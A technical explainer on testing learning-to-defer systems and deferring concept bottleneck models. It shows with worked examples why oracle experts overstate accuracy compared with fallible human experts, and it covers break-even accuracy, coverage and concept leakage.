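# Oracle experts as upper bounds in testing systems that defer to people

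## Systems that defer, and the experts used to test them

In a deferring system, a machine-learning model answers the cases it can handle and passes the rest to a human expert, whose answer becomes the system's answer. This arrangement suits work in which errors have serious consequences and expert time is scarce, such as reading chest X-rays, moderating online content or checking purchases for fraud. Researchers who design such systems rarely have an expert available for testing, so many simulate one. The simplest simulated expert is an oracle, which copies the correct answer from the dataset and so never makes a mistake. Tests with an oracle measure how the system performs with a perfect expert, but they don't establish how well it would perform with a human one.

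### The deferral loss

Classifiers that can decline to answer are older than deferring systems. C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between accuracy and refusals in 1970. In the work that followed, known as rejection learning, every refusal carries the same fixed penalty, whatever happens to the refused case afterwards. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) also takes into account the person who handles the refused cases, and calls this approach learning to defer. In one of its examples, a doctor is even worse than the model at detecting a non-pigmented form of melanoma, so a model that refuses whenever it is unsure would pass those cases to the doctor and the system would get more of them wrong.

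A deferring system has three parts. The model $m$ produces an answer $m(x)$ for the input $x$. The expert produces an answer $h$, possibly with the help of information that the model lacks. The selector $s$ decides which of the two answers counts: if $s(x)=0$ the model answers and the case is a kept case, and if $s(x)=1$ the expert answers and the case is a deferred case. For a case whose correct label is $y$, the zero-one deferral loss is

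$$\mathbb{1}[s(x)=0]\cdot\mathbb{1}[m(x)\neq y]\;+\;\mathbb{1}[s(x)=1]\cdot\big(\lambda+\mathbb{1}[h\neq y]\big)$$

where each bracketed indicator equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it does not. The part before the plus sign charges 1 when the model keeps a case and gets it wrong. The part after it applies to deferred cases only. It charges the defer cost λ for troubling the expert, and a further 1 if the expert errs. Because λ is in the same units as an error, λ = 0.1 means that ten deferrals weigh as much as one wrong answer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked mainly with the version without λ, but noted that their analysis also accommodates an added cost for querying the expert.

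Two figures summarise how such a system performs. Coverage is the share of cases the model keeps. System accuracy is the accuracy of model and expert together, each on the cases it answers:

system accuracy = coverage × (model's accuracy on kept cases) + (1 − coverage) × (expert's accuracy on deferred cases)

Suppose a system receives 1,000 X-rays. The model reads 800 itself, 760 of them correctly, and defers the other 200 to a radiologist, who reads 180 correctly. Coverage is 0.80 and system accuracy is 0.94. With a penalty of λ = 0.1 per deferral, the average loss is 0.08, of which 0.06 comes from errors and 0.02 from deferrals. If the model would have read 120 of the 200 deferred X-rays correctly, its average loss without the radiologist would be 0.12, so deferring lowers the loss. At λ = 0.3 the two losses are equal.

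System accuracy means little unless it is reported with coverage, the share of cases the classifier answers itself. In one experiment in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), a training method reached a system accuracy of about 95% on a ten-class image task while deferring every case. Its classifier was right at most 11.6% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

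The loss also determines the best selector. Let $p_m$ and $p_h$ be the probabilities, given the input, that the model and the expert are right. The expected loss is $1-p_m$ if the system keeps the case and $\lambda+1-p_h$ if it defers, so the best selector defers when $p_h-\lambda\geq p_m$. Mozannar and Sontag proved this rule for λ = 0. Because the selector sees the input but not the label, even the best one will sometimes choose the party that turns out to be wrong. Some designers set a target coverage instead of the deferral penalty λ. The system then scores each case by how much the expert is likely to help and defers those above a threshold chosen to meet the target, as Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*.

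It is impractical to find a good model and selector by minimising the deferral loss directly. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Who Should Predict?* that the problem is computationally hard even when both are linear. The usual alternative is a smooth training loss that treats "defer" as an extra class, written ⊥. In Mozannar and Sontag's version, training pushes the model towards the correct label on every case, and also towards ⊥ when the expert's answer is right. Training therefore already requires a record of what the expert would answer.

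### Concepts and interventions

So far the expert supplies only final answers, but a concept bottleneck model also lets a person contribute at an earlier step. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea in which a network $g$ first predicts properties that people can name, and a second predictor $f$ derives the final answer from those properties alone, so that the output is $f(g(x))$. They tried it on knee X-rays, with ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and on the CUB bird dataset, with 11,788 photographs of 200 species and, in their version, 112 yes-or-no attributes.

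Suppose a model identifies birds using three concepts: striped wing, cone-shaped bill and streaked breast. For a photograph of a sparrow half hidden in grass, it predicts yes, yes and no, and from these values it classifies the bird as a chipping sparrow. The breast is streaked, but grass covers most of it. A birdwatcher who notices the mistake changes the third value to yes, and the model recomputes its final answer as song sparrow. Replacing a predicted concept value in this way is an intervention. Koh and colleagues expected interventions to be useful where people find the concepts, such as wing colour, easier to identify than the final answer, such as the exact species.

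However, somebody has to spot that the third value needs correcting. A standard concept bottleneck model has no mechanism for requesting help. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) objected to this in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, and to the assumption that the person who intervenes is always right. Their deferring concept bottleneck model (DCBM) applies learning to defer to each step separately. Each concept has its own model, expert answer and extra output ⊥, as does the final answer. The concept models take the photograph as input. The species model receives only the concept values, including any that the expert has supplied, and uses them to either name a species or defer.

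In the sparrow example, the DCBM might predict "striped wing" and "cone-shaped bill" itself and output ⊥ for "streaked breast", which the birdwatcher then answers. The species model receives yes for all three concepts and either predicts song sparrow or defers the species as well. Coverage is now measured separately for the task and the concepts. If the system predicts the species itself, task coverage for this photograph is 1, while concept coverage, the average over the concepts, is two thirds.

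The loss is the deferral loss from above, added up over all variables $V$, that is, over every concept and the final answer:

$$\sum_{V}\;\mathbb{1}[m_V\neq\bot]\cdot\mathbb{1}[m_V\neq k_V]\;+\;\mathbb{1}[m_V=\bot]\cdot\big(\lambda+\mathbb{1}[h_V\neq k_V]\big)$$

Here $m_V$ is the model's output for that variable, $h_V$ is the expert's answer and $k_V$ is the dataset label. With λ = 0.1, a DCBM that defers nothing and gets both the breast and the species wrong has a loss of 2. If it defers the breast to a birdwatcher who answers correctly, and it then gets the species right, the loss is 0.1. If the birdwatcher is also wrong and the species is still wrong, the loss is 2.1, which is higher than if it had not deferred.

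This sum affects how to read DCBM results because it gives an error on one concept the same weight as an error on the species, and a question to the expert about one concept the same penalty as a question about the species. Pugnana and colleagues concede that the equal penalty may be impractical, since concepts should be easier for a person to supply. They also train the concept models independently of the species model, because their proof that the training loss has the right minimum depends on it. A concept model trained this way learns to defer where the expert is better at that concept, whether or not the concept affects the species prediction.

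### An answer for every case

The selector may send any case to the expert, and nobody knows beforehand which ones it will pick. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for deferral in fraud detection, therefore requires a test set to contain each expert's prediction for every instance. Testing one fixed selector would take fewer predictions, but most researchers vary the penalty for deferring or compare several training methods over the whole range of coverage. Each variation moves cases from the model to the expert, including cases that no earlier selector would have deferred.

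Records from a system already in use do not fill the gap. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of fraud analysts who review perhaps 5% of purchases, the ones on which the model was least confident. The analysts' record on these purchases is a poor guide to how they would do on the rest. Palomba and colleagues worked out what an evaluator can still learn from such data. If the model's answers are also available for the deferred cases, comparing them with the human answers gives the effect of each deferral exactly. Otherwise, the evaluator can estimate the effect only near the threshold, by comparing cases that narrowly missed deferral with cases that narrowly qualified. Neither method provides evidence of how the expert would have handled most of the cases the model kept, or therefore of how a selector that defers much more would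 perform.

A DCBM needs many more expert answers. Each photograph in the CUB dataset requires answers for 112 concepts and a species, so a complete set has more than 1.3 million entries. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) points out that theoretical work on deferral generally assumes this information is already available or can be collected without a budget limit.

### Stand-ins for a live expert

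Researchers fill the expert's place with recorded human labels, with synthetic experts or with oracles.

**Recorded human labels** are answers that people gave earlier to the same cases. They are the most expensive option, so the datasets are few and small. CIFAR-10H, which many deferral papers use, has labels for 10,000 small images in ten classes from about 2,700 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Alves and colleagues found only two public datasets of real decisions suitable for training systems that choose among several experts. One has 4,374 chest X-rays with readings from 22 experts. The other has 1,471 tweets that 170 crowd workers checked for hate speech, with each worker labelling 87 on average.

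Recorded labels are only useful if the expert's answer and the correct label are separate. For X-rays, Mozannar and colleagues describe a clean separation, in which three or more radiologists agree on the label and another radiologist, who took no part, serves as the expert. For hate speech, they had to use a weaker separation, in which the label is the annotators' consensus and the expert's answer is drawn at random from the same annotations. Because the expert's answer also counted toward the consensus, the expert's measured accuracy is likely to be somewhat inflated. A recorded "expert" also does not always correspond to a person. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), each of three experts is a group of CIFAR-10H annotations from which the experiment draws one label at random, after adding noise.

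**Synthetic experts** are simulated experts with errors built in by a stated rule. They need little more than computing time, can answer any number of cases and let the researcher set their accuracy, but the rule is hard to choose. Madras and colleagues, who had trouble obtaining real decision data, trained a second classifier on extra information and used it as the decision-maker. Its error rate on data about reoffending was 24%, compared with 29% for the baseline model. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert who is perfect on some of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and guesses on the others. Alves and colleagues criticise both designs because a classifier that learned from much the same data as the model may agree with it more than a person would, and an expert whose skill depends on a single feature is too easy for a selector to learn. They simulated 50 fraud analysts whose probability of error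 depends on many features of the case and, for some analysts, on the score the model gave it.

An oracle expert answers with the correct labels, which any test already needs for scoring, so it requires no extra annotation and no rule about human error. This explains much of its appeal, particularly for concepts, where human answers are even rarer.

One study may combine all of these. Pugnana and colleagues used oracles and synthetic experts with 80% and 60% accuracy on artificial data. For CIFAR-10H, recorded human labels were available for the final answer but not for the concepts, so they used an oracle for the concepts. For CUB, they used an oracle for the species and generated error-prone concept answers from the annotators' recorded uncertainty. Saying that a system was tested "with an oracle" is therefore incomplete without specifying which questions the oracle answered.

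The word also covers a third role, in which the oracle answers no questions at all:

- An oracle task expert always gives the dataset label as its final answer, and so limits what any human expert could add on the deferred cases.
- An oracle concept expert always gives the dataset's concept labels, which removes errors in the concepts but not errors in the step from concepts to final answer.
- An oracle selector sees the correct label and picks whichever of model and expert is right, if either is, so that the only errors left are those on which both are wrong.

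## The oracle task expert

An oracle task expert is right on every case it receives, so the expert's accuracy disappears from the formula for system accuracy. Write $c$ for coverage and $a$ for the model's accuracy on the cases it keeps. With an oracle,

$$\text{system accuracy} = ca + (1-c)$$

The only errors left are the model's errors on the cases it keeps. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) derives the same expression for a model that screens text for toxicity and passes some of it to human moderators. It calls the result oracle-collaborative accuracy, where "oracle" refers to the assumption that the moderators are always right.

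### The shortfall with a human expert

A person who is right on a share $e$ of the deferred cases brings system accuracy to $ca + (1-c)e$. Subtracting this from the oracle figure leaves

$$\text{shortfall} = (1-c)(1-e)$$

which is the share of cases deferred times the expert's error rate on them. That error rate may be higher than the expert's overall rate, if the selector picks out cases that people also find hard.

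The shortfall from the oracle figure cannot exceed the share of cases deferred. If fraud analysts review 5% of purchases and judge 80% of those correctly, the system's accuracy is one percentage point below its oracle figure. If they review half of all purchases with the same accuracy, it is ten points below. An oracle result is therefore a fairly close estimate at high coverage if the expert is reasonably competent, but it may be far too optimistic at low coverage.

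The formula holds only if the oracle and the person work with the same model and selector, and researchers score them against the same labels. Using the same model keeps $a$ the same, and using the same selector ensures that they receive the same cases.

Retraining the system for a new expert breaks the first two conditions, because the new model will have different strengths and the new selector will usually defer different cases. The old oracle accuracy is then no longer an upper bound. For example, a system that keeps 90% of cases and gets 96% of them right has an oracle accuracy of 0.964. After retraining, it might keep only 50%, get 98% of them right, and reach 0.98 with a human expert who is right on 98% of the deferred cases.

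In a DCBM, changing the expert can break the selector condition even without retraining. If a fallible birdwatcher replaces the oracle on the concepts as well as on the species, the species model receives different concept values and may defer different photographs. The formula applies only when the expert changes on the final answer alone and the concept answers stay fixed.

The third condition means the oracle figure is a ceiling on agreement with the dataset. When a label is wrong and the person is right, the test counts the person as wrong and the oracle as right.

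### Break-even accuracy

Suppose a model gets 910 of 1,000 cases right when it answers all of them. With a selector it keeps 700 cases and gets 665 of those right, so $c = 0.7$ and $a = 0.95$. An oracle answers the other 300 correctly, which gives a system accuracy of 0.965. An expert who is right on 80% of the deferred cases adds only 240 correct answers, for a system accuracy of 0.905. The system is 5.5 points more accurate than the model alone with the oracle, but 0.5 points less accurate with this expert.

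The explanation lies in the 300 deferred cases. The model would have got 910 − 665 = 245 of them right, or about 81.7%. This is the break-even accuracy, the expert accuracy on deferred cases at which deferring gains nothing over the model alone. If $m$ is the model's accuracy on all cases,

$$\text{break-even accuracy} = \frac{m - ca}{1-c}$$

Researchers can calculate the break-even accuracy from the model's own answers on the cases it deferred, without any expert answers. They can therefore report it from the same test as the oracle accuracy, and a hospital or a bank could compare that figure with what it knows about its own staff's accuracy.

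*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration* uses the complementary figure, review efficiency, which is the share of reviewed cases that the model had wrong. In the example it is 55 out of 300, or 18.3%. Oracle accuracy equals the model's own accuracy plus review efficiency times the share of cases reviewed: 0.91 + 0.183 × 0.3 = 0.965. The formula has no term for correct answers that reviewers spoil, because an oracle corrects all 55 errors and leaves the 245 correct answers as they were. A person who errs on 20% of cases, whether or not the model had them right, corrects 44 of the 55 errors and spoils 49 of the 245 correct answers, a net loss of five.

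The defer cost λ further increases the accuracy the expert needs. At λ = 0.1, an expert has to be right on about 91.7% of these deferred cases before deferring them lowers the average loss. If λ is above 0.183, deferring them does not lower the average loss even with an oracle.

The calculation also needs a fair figure for the model's accuracy on its own. When designers train the model and selector together, the model may specialise in the cases it keeps and learn little about the rest. Leitão and colleagues warn that such a classifier is useless on the cases it was likely to defer, so a fraud system would suffer badly if its analysts became unavailable. The break-even accuracy for such a model would also be misleadingly low. The classifier mentioned earlier deferred every case and was right at most 11.6% of the time, so an expert would break even at 11.6%. The proper comparison is with a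 model trained to answer every case by itself.

### Coverage and reversed rankings

If a system defers every case, $c = 0$ and its oracle accuracy is 100%, however bad the model is. Deferring more cases never lowers oracle accuracy, because an oracle never turns a right answer into a wrong one. *DeCoDe* (2025), which proposes another concept-based deferral method, criticises many frameworks for treating deferral as a safe fallback and implicitly assuming that people are more reliable than models. An oracle test builds in that assumption by using an expert who is always right.

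An oracle accuracy therefore needs a baseline as well as a coverage figure. If a selector picks cases at random, the model's accuracy on kept cases stays at $m$, and the oracle accuracy is $cm + (1-c)$. For the model above, deferring 300 random cases would give 0.937, which accounts for 2.7 of the 5.5 points that the oracle appeared to add. The other 2.8 points came from the selector's choice of cases.

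Plotting oracle accuracy against coverage as the threshold or defer cost varies is more informative than reporting a single point. Random deferral gives a straight line from 1 at zero coverage to $m$ at full coverage, and the height of the system's curve above that line measures how well the selector finds the model's errors. Researchers can also use the curves to compare two systems at equal coverage. A person who is equally accurate on both sets of deferred cases adds the same amount to each system's accuracy, so the systems rank the same with that person as with the oracle.

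The ranking can reverse when the systems have different coverages. Suppose system A keeps 50% of cases and gets 98% of them right, while system B keeps 90% and gets 96% right. System accuracy then depends on the expert as follows.

| Expert's accuracy on deferred cases | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (oracle) | 0.990 | 0.964 |
| 93.5% | 0.9575 | 0.9575 |
| 80% | 0.890 | 0.944 |

A scores 2.6 points higher than the other system with an oracle, but 5.4 points lower with an expert who is right 80% of the time. The two score the same when the expert is right 93.5% of the time.

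A and B could be the same model with two thresholds, in which case A defers everything B defers plus another 40% of cases. The model is right on 93.5% of those extra cases, so deferring them helps only if the expert does better than that, which explains the crossing point. Someone who chose the threshold by oracle accuracy would defer them however accurate the real expert was.

Adding a penalty λ for each deferral would have put A and B in the right order in this example. With an oracle and λ = 0.1, the average loss is 0.060 for A and 0.046 for B, and B stays ahead at any λ above 0.065. That threshold equals the error rate of an expert who is right 93.5% of the time, because an expert who errs at a constant rate adds that rate to the expected loss of every deferral, exactly as λ does. For example, an expert who is right 80% of the time with λ = 0 and an oracle with λ = 0.2 both give A a loss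 of 0.11 and B a loss of 0.056.

An oracle curve over the full range of λ can therefore also be used to estimate the average loss with an imperfect expert. For an expert who errs on 20% of cases at a defer cost of 0.1, the estimate is the oracle's loss at λ = 0.3. This conversion works only if the expert's error rate does not depend on the case. If it does, the selector has to learn which cases the expert handles well, and how well it learns this depends on the expert answers used in training.

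### The rule a selector learns

Pugnana and colleagues train each part of a DCBM with a loss that has three terms. Take one variable with $K$ classes, and let $q_k$ be the network's output for class $k$ and $q_\bot$ its output for deferring. All outputs are positive and add up to 1. In the common cross-entropy form, the loss on a case with label $y$ and expert answer $h$ is

$$-\log q_y\;-\;(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{1}[h=y]\,\log q_\bot\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{1}[h\neq y]\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log q_k$$

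The first two terms match those in Mozannar and Sontag's training loss, except that the factor $1-\lambda$ weakens the push towards deferring. The third term applies only when the expert is wrong, and pushes up the outputs for all the ordinary classes at the expense of deferring.

Nobody knows in advance whether the expert will be right on a particular case, so the ideal outputs depend on the average over all cases with the same input $x$. Let $\eta_k(x)$ be the probability that class $k$ is correct, and $p_h(x)$ the probability that the expert is right. The average loss is

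$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\eta_k(x)+\lambda(1-p_h(x))\big]\log q_k\;-\;(1-\lambda)\,p_h(x)\,\log q_\bot$$

A weighted sum of this kind is smallest when each output is proportional to its weight, which here is the factor in front of its logarithm. The system defers when $q_\bot$ is the largest output, and so when

$$(1-\lambda)\,p_h(x) \;>\; \max_k \eta_k(x) + \lambda(1-p_h(x))$$

The product $\lambda p_h(x)$ appears with a minus sign on both sides and cancels, which leaves

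$$\max_k \eta_k(x) \;<\; p_h(x)-\lambda$$

This rule is the best selector for the deferral loss, given earlier, with the model's confidence (its top class probability) used as its chance of being right. Pugnana and colleagues ran their main experiments with another form of the loss, the asymmetric softmax, and their consistency theorem implies the same rule for it. For the final answer in a DCBM, $x$ stands for the concept values, so the species model cannot account for anything that affects a birdwatcher's accuracy but is missing from the concepts, such as how blurred the photograph is.

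With an oracle, $p_h(x) = 1$ for every case, so the rule is to defer when confidence is below $1-\lambda$. This is Chow's 1970 rule for rejecting cases below a fixed confidence. Consistent with this rule, Pugnana and colleagues' DCBM deferred almost every final answer to an oracle when λ was close to zero.

Two other papers make the same reduction in different ways. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) considers a model that can pass cases to a second model, and recovers the classical theory of rejection by assuming that the second model is always right. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) recovers it by removing the expert's errors from the deferral loss, leaving only the fixed cost. The two steps are equivalent because an expert who makes no errors adds nothing to the error term.

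Chow's rule requires very little information. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a two-class task with a rejection cost of 0.2, where the system only needs to know whether one class has a probability above 0.8, not whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. If the expert's accuracy varies between 60% and 100%, the threshold at the same cost varies between 0.4 and 0.8, and the system has to estimate it for each case.

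The network's ideal outputs also differ with an oracle. When λ = 0.1, the ideal value of $q_\bot$, the output that should carry information about the expert, is 0.9/1.9 (about 0.47) for every input.

Suppose the real expert is right 80% of the time, λ is 0.1, and the model has a confidence of 0.85 on a case. The correct threshold is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the system should keep the case. A selector trained with an oracle has a threshold of 0.9 and defers it. The chance of a correct answer drops from 0.85 to 0.80, and the expected loss doubles from 0.15 to 0.30. The same selector wrongly defers every case with a confidence between 0.7 and 0.9. Between 0.7 and 0.8, the expert is more accurate than the model, but by less than λ.

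Raising λ to 0.3 during oracle training would repair the threshold if this expert were equally accurate on all cases, but no value of λ can repair it when accuracy varies. For example, a birdwatcher might always recognise sparrows but be right on only 60% of gulls, and a model might have a confidence of 0.75 on one photograph of each. At λ = 0.1 the threshold should be 0.9 for the sparrow and 0.5 for the gull, so the system should defer the sparrow and keep the gull. A selector with a single threshold must defer both or keep both. If it defers both, an oracle test counts both answers as correct, so the test cannot show that a system has learned where its expert is competent.

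An experiment with fallible experts indicates that this matters in practice. In *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022) studied selectors that estimate the expert's error rate and add it to the defer cost. In an experiment reported in the supplementary material, they trained networks on three image datasets and gave them "specialist" experts to defer to. They compared Chow's fixed threshold with one that used the estimated error rate, on networks trained in the same way. Chow's rule generally produced lower accuracy for a given share of deferred cases. With an oracle as the expert, the two thresholds would have been identical, because an oracle's error rate is zero.

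### Effects on the model

When the model and selector learn together, the expert's answers also influence the model. Mozannar and Sontag describe a task with two groups of cases and a model that can only separate classes with a straight line. No single line works for both groups, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. The model should therefore learn the smaller group and defer the larger one to the expert. A model that ignored the expert would try to fit both groups and probably fail on both.

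In a variant of the example, the groups are equally large, and a straight line can separate the classes in either group but not in both. The expert is right on every case in the first group and on 60% of the second. The best system learns the second group, defers the first to the expert and makes no mistakes. If the training data contains oracle answers, the expert appears perfect on both groups, so training may just as well produce a system that learns the first group and defers the second. That system is right on only 80% of cases when the real expert takes over, yet both systems score 100% in an oracle test. Adjusting the threshold afterwards would not fix the worse system, because its model never learned the second group.

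Mozannar and Sontag's training loss includes an optional weight that makes training focus on the cases the expert gets wrong. An oracle gets none wrong, so the weight is the same for every case.

Oracle training can also conceal a fault in the training method. Narasimhan and colleagues found that when the expert is fallible and deferring carries a fixed cost, a standard deferral loss makes the model underfit, performing poorly even on its training data. They trained a small image network on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, with a larger network as the expert, and the small network's training accuracy dropped markedly as the cost rose. When they repeated the experiment with only the fixed cost, as if the expert were perfect, training accuracy did not drop.

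They traced the problem to a term that pushes up the outputs for all classes at once. The third term of the DCBM loss has the same form. If the expert is always wrong on a case, and the correct class among 100 is certain, then at λ = 0.1 the ideal output for the correct class is only 0.10, against about 0.009 for each of the others. The correct class still has the largest output, but a network trained on limited data can easily confuse such small values, and the differences shrink as the number of classes grows. The version of the loss that Narasimhan and colleagues trained applies the term to every case. The tighter version, which matches the DCBM loss, applies it only where the expert is wrong, and they expect that version to underfit too.

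Pugnana and colleagues saw no notable difference between their loss and a variant designed to avoid this kind of smoothing. However, they compared the two on the artificial dataset, and the variable most exposed to the problem is the bird species, which has 200 classes. Because an oracle answered for the species, the third term was always zero for that variable.

### Training on an oracle and testing on one

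An oracle can supply the expert answers for training, for testing or for both, and different conclusions follow in each case.

Testing a finished system with an oracle is a legitimate way to find its ceiling, whatever expert its designers used in training, and to separate the model's remaining errors from the expert's. But it is a poor way to choose between training methods. Suppose the model has a confidence of 0.85 on each of 1,000 cases, λ = 0.1, and the human expert is right 80% of the time. A selector trained on that person's answers keeps all the cases, and the system gets about 850 right whoever the expert is. A selector trained on an oracle defers them all, and the system gets 1,000 right in the oracle test but 800 with the person. The first selector learned the correct rule, yet it scores 15 points lower than the second in the oracle test and 5 points higher in use.

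Training on an oracle is a reasonable shortcut when the eventual expert is nearly perfect. Assuming that the model itself stays the same and its confidence is accurate, an oracle-trained selector defers a case only if the model's chance of error exceeds λ. Deferring to the real expert has an expected loss of λ plus the expert's error rate, so the extra loss from a wrong deferral is smaller than the expert's error rate on that case. For an expert who errs on 2% of cases, the extra loss is below 0.02, which may be less than the uncertainty in the other figures. For an expert who errs on 20%, it can approach 0.2. Training on an oracle at a higher λ, to allow for the expert's errors, is also defensible if there is evidence that the error rate is much the same across cases.

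Using an oracle for both amounts to studying rejection. This is legitimate if the research question is about rejection, such as how well a model's confidence identifies its own errors, or if the answer to a deferred case is correct by definition. Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, in *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, explicitly assume that the expert is correct. Their system classifies a stream of user queries and can either consult a costly human expert for the correct label or guess without learning whether it was right. They measure its losses against those of an oracle with free access to the expert. The aim is to consult the expert as little as possible, and since the expert is never wrong in this problem, the results do not depend on how the system would handle a mistaken one.

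Claims that a system complements a particular person require that person's answers, or a good simulation of them, in both training and testing. Narasimhan and colleagues' method reduces the work by estimating the class probabilities and the expert's error rate once, then applying any penalty for deferring without retraining. They prove that the resulting loss exceeds the best possible by at most the sum of a term for errors in the class probabilities and twice the average error in the estimated expert error rate. If that estimate is off by 0.05 on average, it adds at most 0.1. The guarantee covers the whole range of inputs, so estimating the error rate still requires expert answers on cases of every kind.

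Checking a finished system takes fewer answers, since the person only has to judge the deferred cases, but it can still take many. In the example with 300 deferred cases, the 80% expert corrected 44 of the model's errors and changed 49 of its correct answers to wrong ones. On a sample of that size, chance could shift the difference by about 19 answers in either direction, so a net loss of five would not show that the expert made the system worse. Confirming a difference that small would take more than 4,000 deferred cases.

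## The oracle concept expert

An oracle task expert gives an upper bound on the system's accuracy when it defers to a person, as long as the model and selector stay the same. An oracle concept expert does not necessarily give one, because the predictor can still derive a wrong final answer from true concept values.

### The ground-truth intervention test

Koh and colleagues set the pattern for testing interventions by using an oracle concept expert in place of a person. They replaced one predicted value with the dataset label, then a second, and so on, and plotted task accuracy (the accuracy of the final answer) against the number of values replaced.

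On the knee X-rays, the oracle supplied the concepts in a fixed order, starting with those that had helped most on a separate set of cases. Replacing two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3. On the bird photographs, the oracle answered for whole groups of attributes, because many of the 112 attributes describe the same property. One query about wing colour, for example, settled "red wing", "black wing" and every other wing colour. The oracle supplied the groups in random order, and it took several to produce a large gain.

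Koh and colleagues called the bird results optimistic because the test assumes that experts identify every concept correctly and that all birds of a species share the same concept values. The knee results are closer to human evidence because a single radiologist supplied most of the concept labels. Koh and colleagues took these results as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, but said that showing this would require more careful human studies. The knee test treats the radiologist's reading as the truth, so it cannot show what happens when that reading is wrong.

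### True values that produce wrong answers

Suppose two switches control a staircase light, which is on when exactly one switch is on. The label "light on" is the exclusive-or of two concepts, "left switch on" and "right switch on". In one photograph the left switch is on and the right one is off, but the model predicts the reverse. Both concept predictions are wrong, but the predicted label, "light on", is correct. If an oracle corrects only the left switch, the model then treats both switches as on and predicts "light off", which is wrong. Correcting the right switch as well restores the correct label.

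A person who makes mistakes about a concept can still do better than the oracle here. For example, an electrician might have mounted both switches upside down in ten of 100 photographed houses, so that each looks on when it is off. The model misreads both switches in those ten houses and none elsewhere, so its errors cancel and all 100 final answers are right. An oracle that answers only for the left switch corrects one of the two errors in each of the ten houses, which makes those final answers wrong and lowers task accuracy to 90%. A person who judges the left switch by its appearance makes the same ten mistakes as the model, so task accuracy stays at 100%.

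The result depends on whose errors coincide. If the person also errs in 10% of houses, independently of the model, task accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which is below the oracle's figure. If the model misreads each switch independently in 10% of cases, task accuracy is 0.82 without an intervention, 0.90 with one true value and 1 with two, so the curve rises as expected. But people and models look at the same image, and a shadow or an odd angle may well mislead both.

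A test can also go wrong in how it defines a correct value. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) selected bird photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly. Interventions should have changed nothing, but the task error kept rising, to more than seven times its initial value. They traced the rise to entering zero for any attribute that is not visible, a common practice that Koh and colleagues had followed. If leaves hide the wings of a black tern, the test replaces the correct prediction "black wing" with "not black". A birdwatcher who recognised the bird from its other features could leave the prediction alone and do better than the simulated expert.

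### Independent, sequential and joint training

The effect of a true concept value also depends on the values the final predictor received in training. Koh and colleagues compared three methods:

- In independent training, the final predictor learns from the dataset's concept labels.
- In sequential training, the concept model learns first, and the final predictor then learns from its predictions.
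- In joint training, both learn at once, so the concept values can shift away from their labels if that improves the final answer.

An oracle supplies the same kind of values that an independently trained predictor learned from. The other two predictors learned from model outputs, which have a different distribution. On the X-rays, the independent model had the lowest error when the oracle replaced all ten concepts, but did slightly worse than the others without interventions. On the birds, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of photographs before any intervention and the independent model 24.0%, but interventions helped the independent model more. The ranking of training methods therefore depends on how many concepts the expert will provide values for.

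After joint training, replacing predicted concepts with true values can make a model's final predictions worse. When Koh and colleagues gave concept errors very little weight in training, this replacement slightly increased the knee model's error.

Part of the difference on the birds may come from how the test enters an answer. The sequential and joint predictors took raw scores without fixed limits, so no score corresponded exactly to "yes". The researchers entered a score near the top or bottom of the range seen in training. When they retrained the joint model to use probabilities, which run from 0 to 1, interventions worked better, although the error before any intervention rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

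Shin and colleagues found a stronger effect on SkinCon, a set of skin images labeled with clinical concepts. Replacing concept values with the true ones increased the error of the sequential and joint models, regardless of which concepts were replaced first. They suspected information leakage, in which a concept value carries information beyond the concept itself.

### Leakage through soft concept values

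A concept model usually outputs a soft value, such as a probability of 0.7, whereas a dataset label is a hard value, 0 or 1. Suppose two equally common species both have striped wings, but one has bolder stripes. The concept model outputs 0.95 for the species with bolder stripes and 0.70 for the other, and both predictions are correct because they are above 0.5. A final predictor trained on these outputs can place a threshold between the two values and tell the species apart every time. When an oracle replaces both values with 1, the difference disappears and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

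Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two forms of leakage using mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Let $C_i$ be the true value of concept $i$, $\hat C_i$ the model's representation of it, and $Y$ the final label. Task leakage occurs when

$$I(\hat C_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y)$$

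so that the model's version of the concept reveals more about the final label than the true value does. Inter-concept leakage is the same inequality with another concept $C_j$ in place of $Y$. In the example of the striped wings, the true value reveals nothing about which of the two species is in the photograph, while the soft value reveals it completely.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrated leakage on artificial data whose concepts carried no information about the label. A model with soft concept values still classified the data accurately, which only leakage can explain. With hard values, accuracy fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing.

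Rounding concept values to 0 or 1 before the final step limits leakage, and so does independent training on hard labels. However, *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that independent training reduces performance because the two parts of the model cannot adapt to each other. Rounding may not be sufficient, since hard values can still leak information through concepts that are irrelevant to the task, according to *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024).

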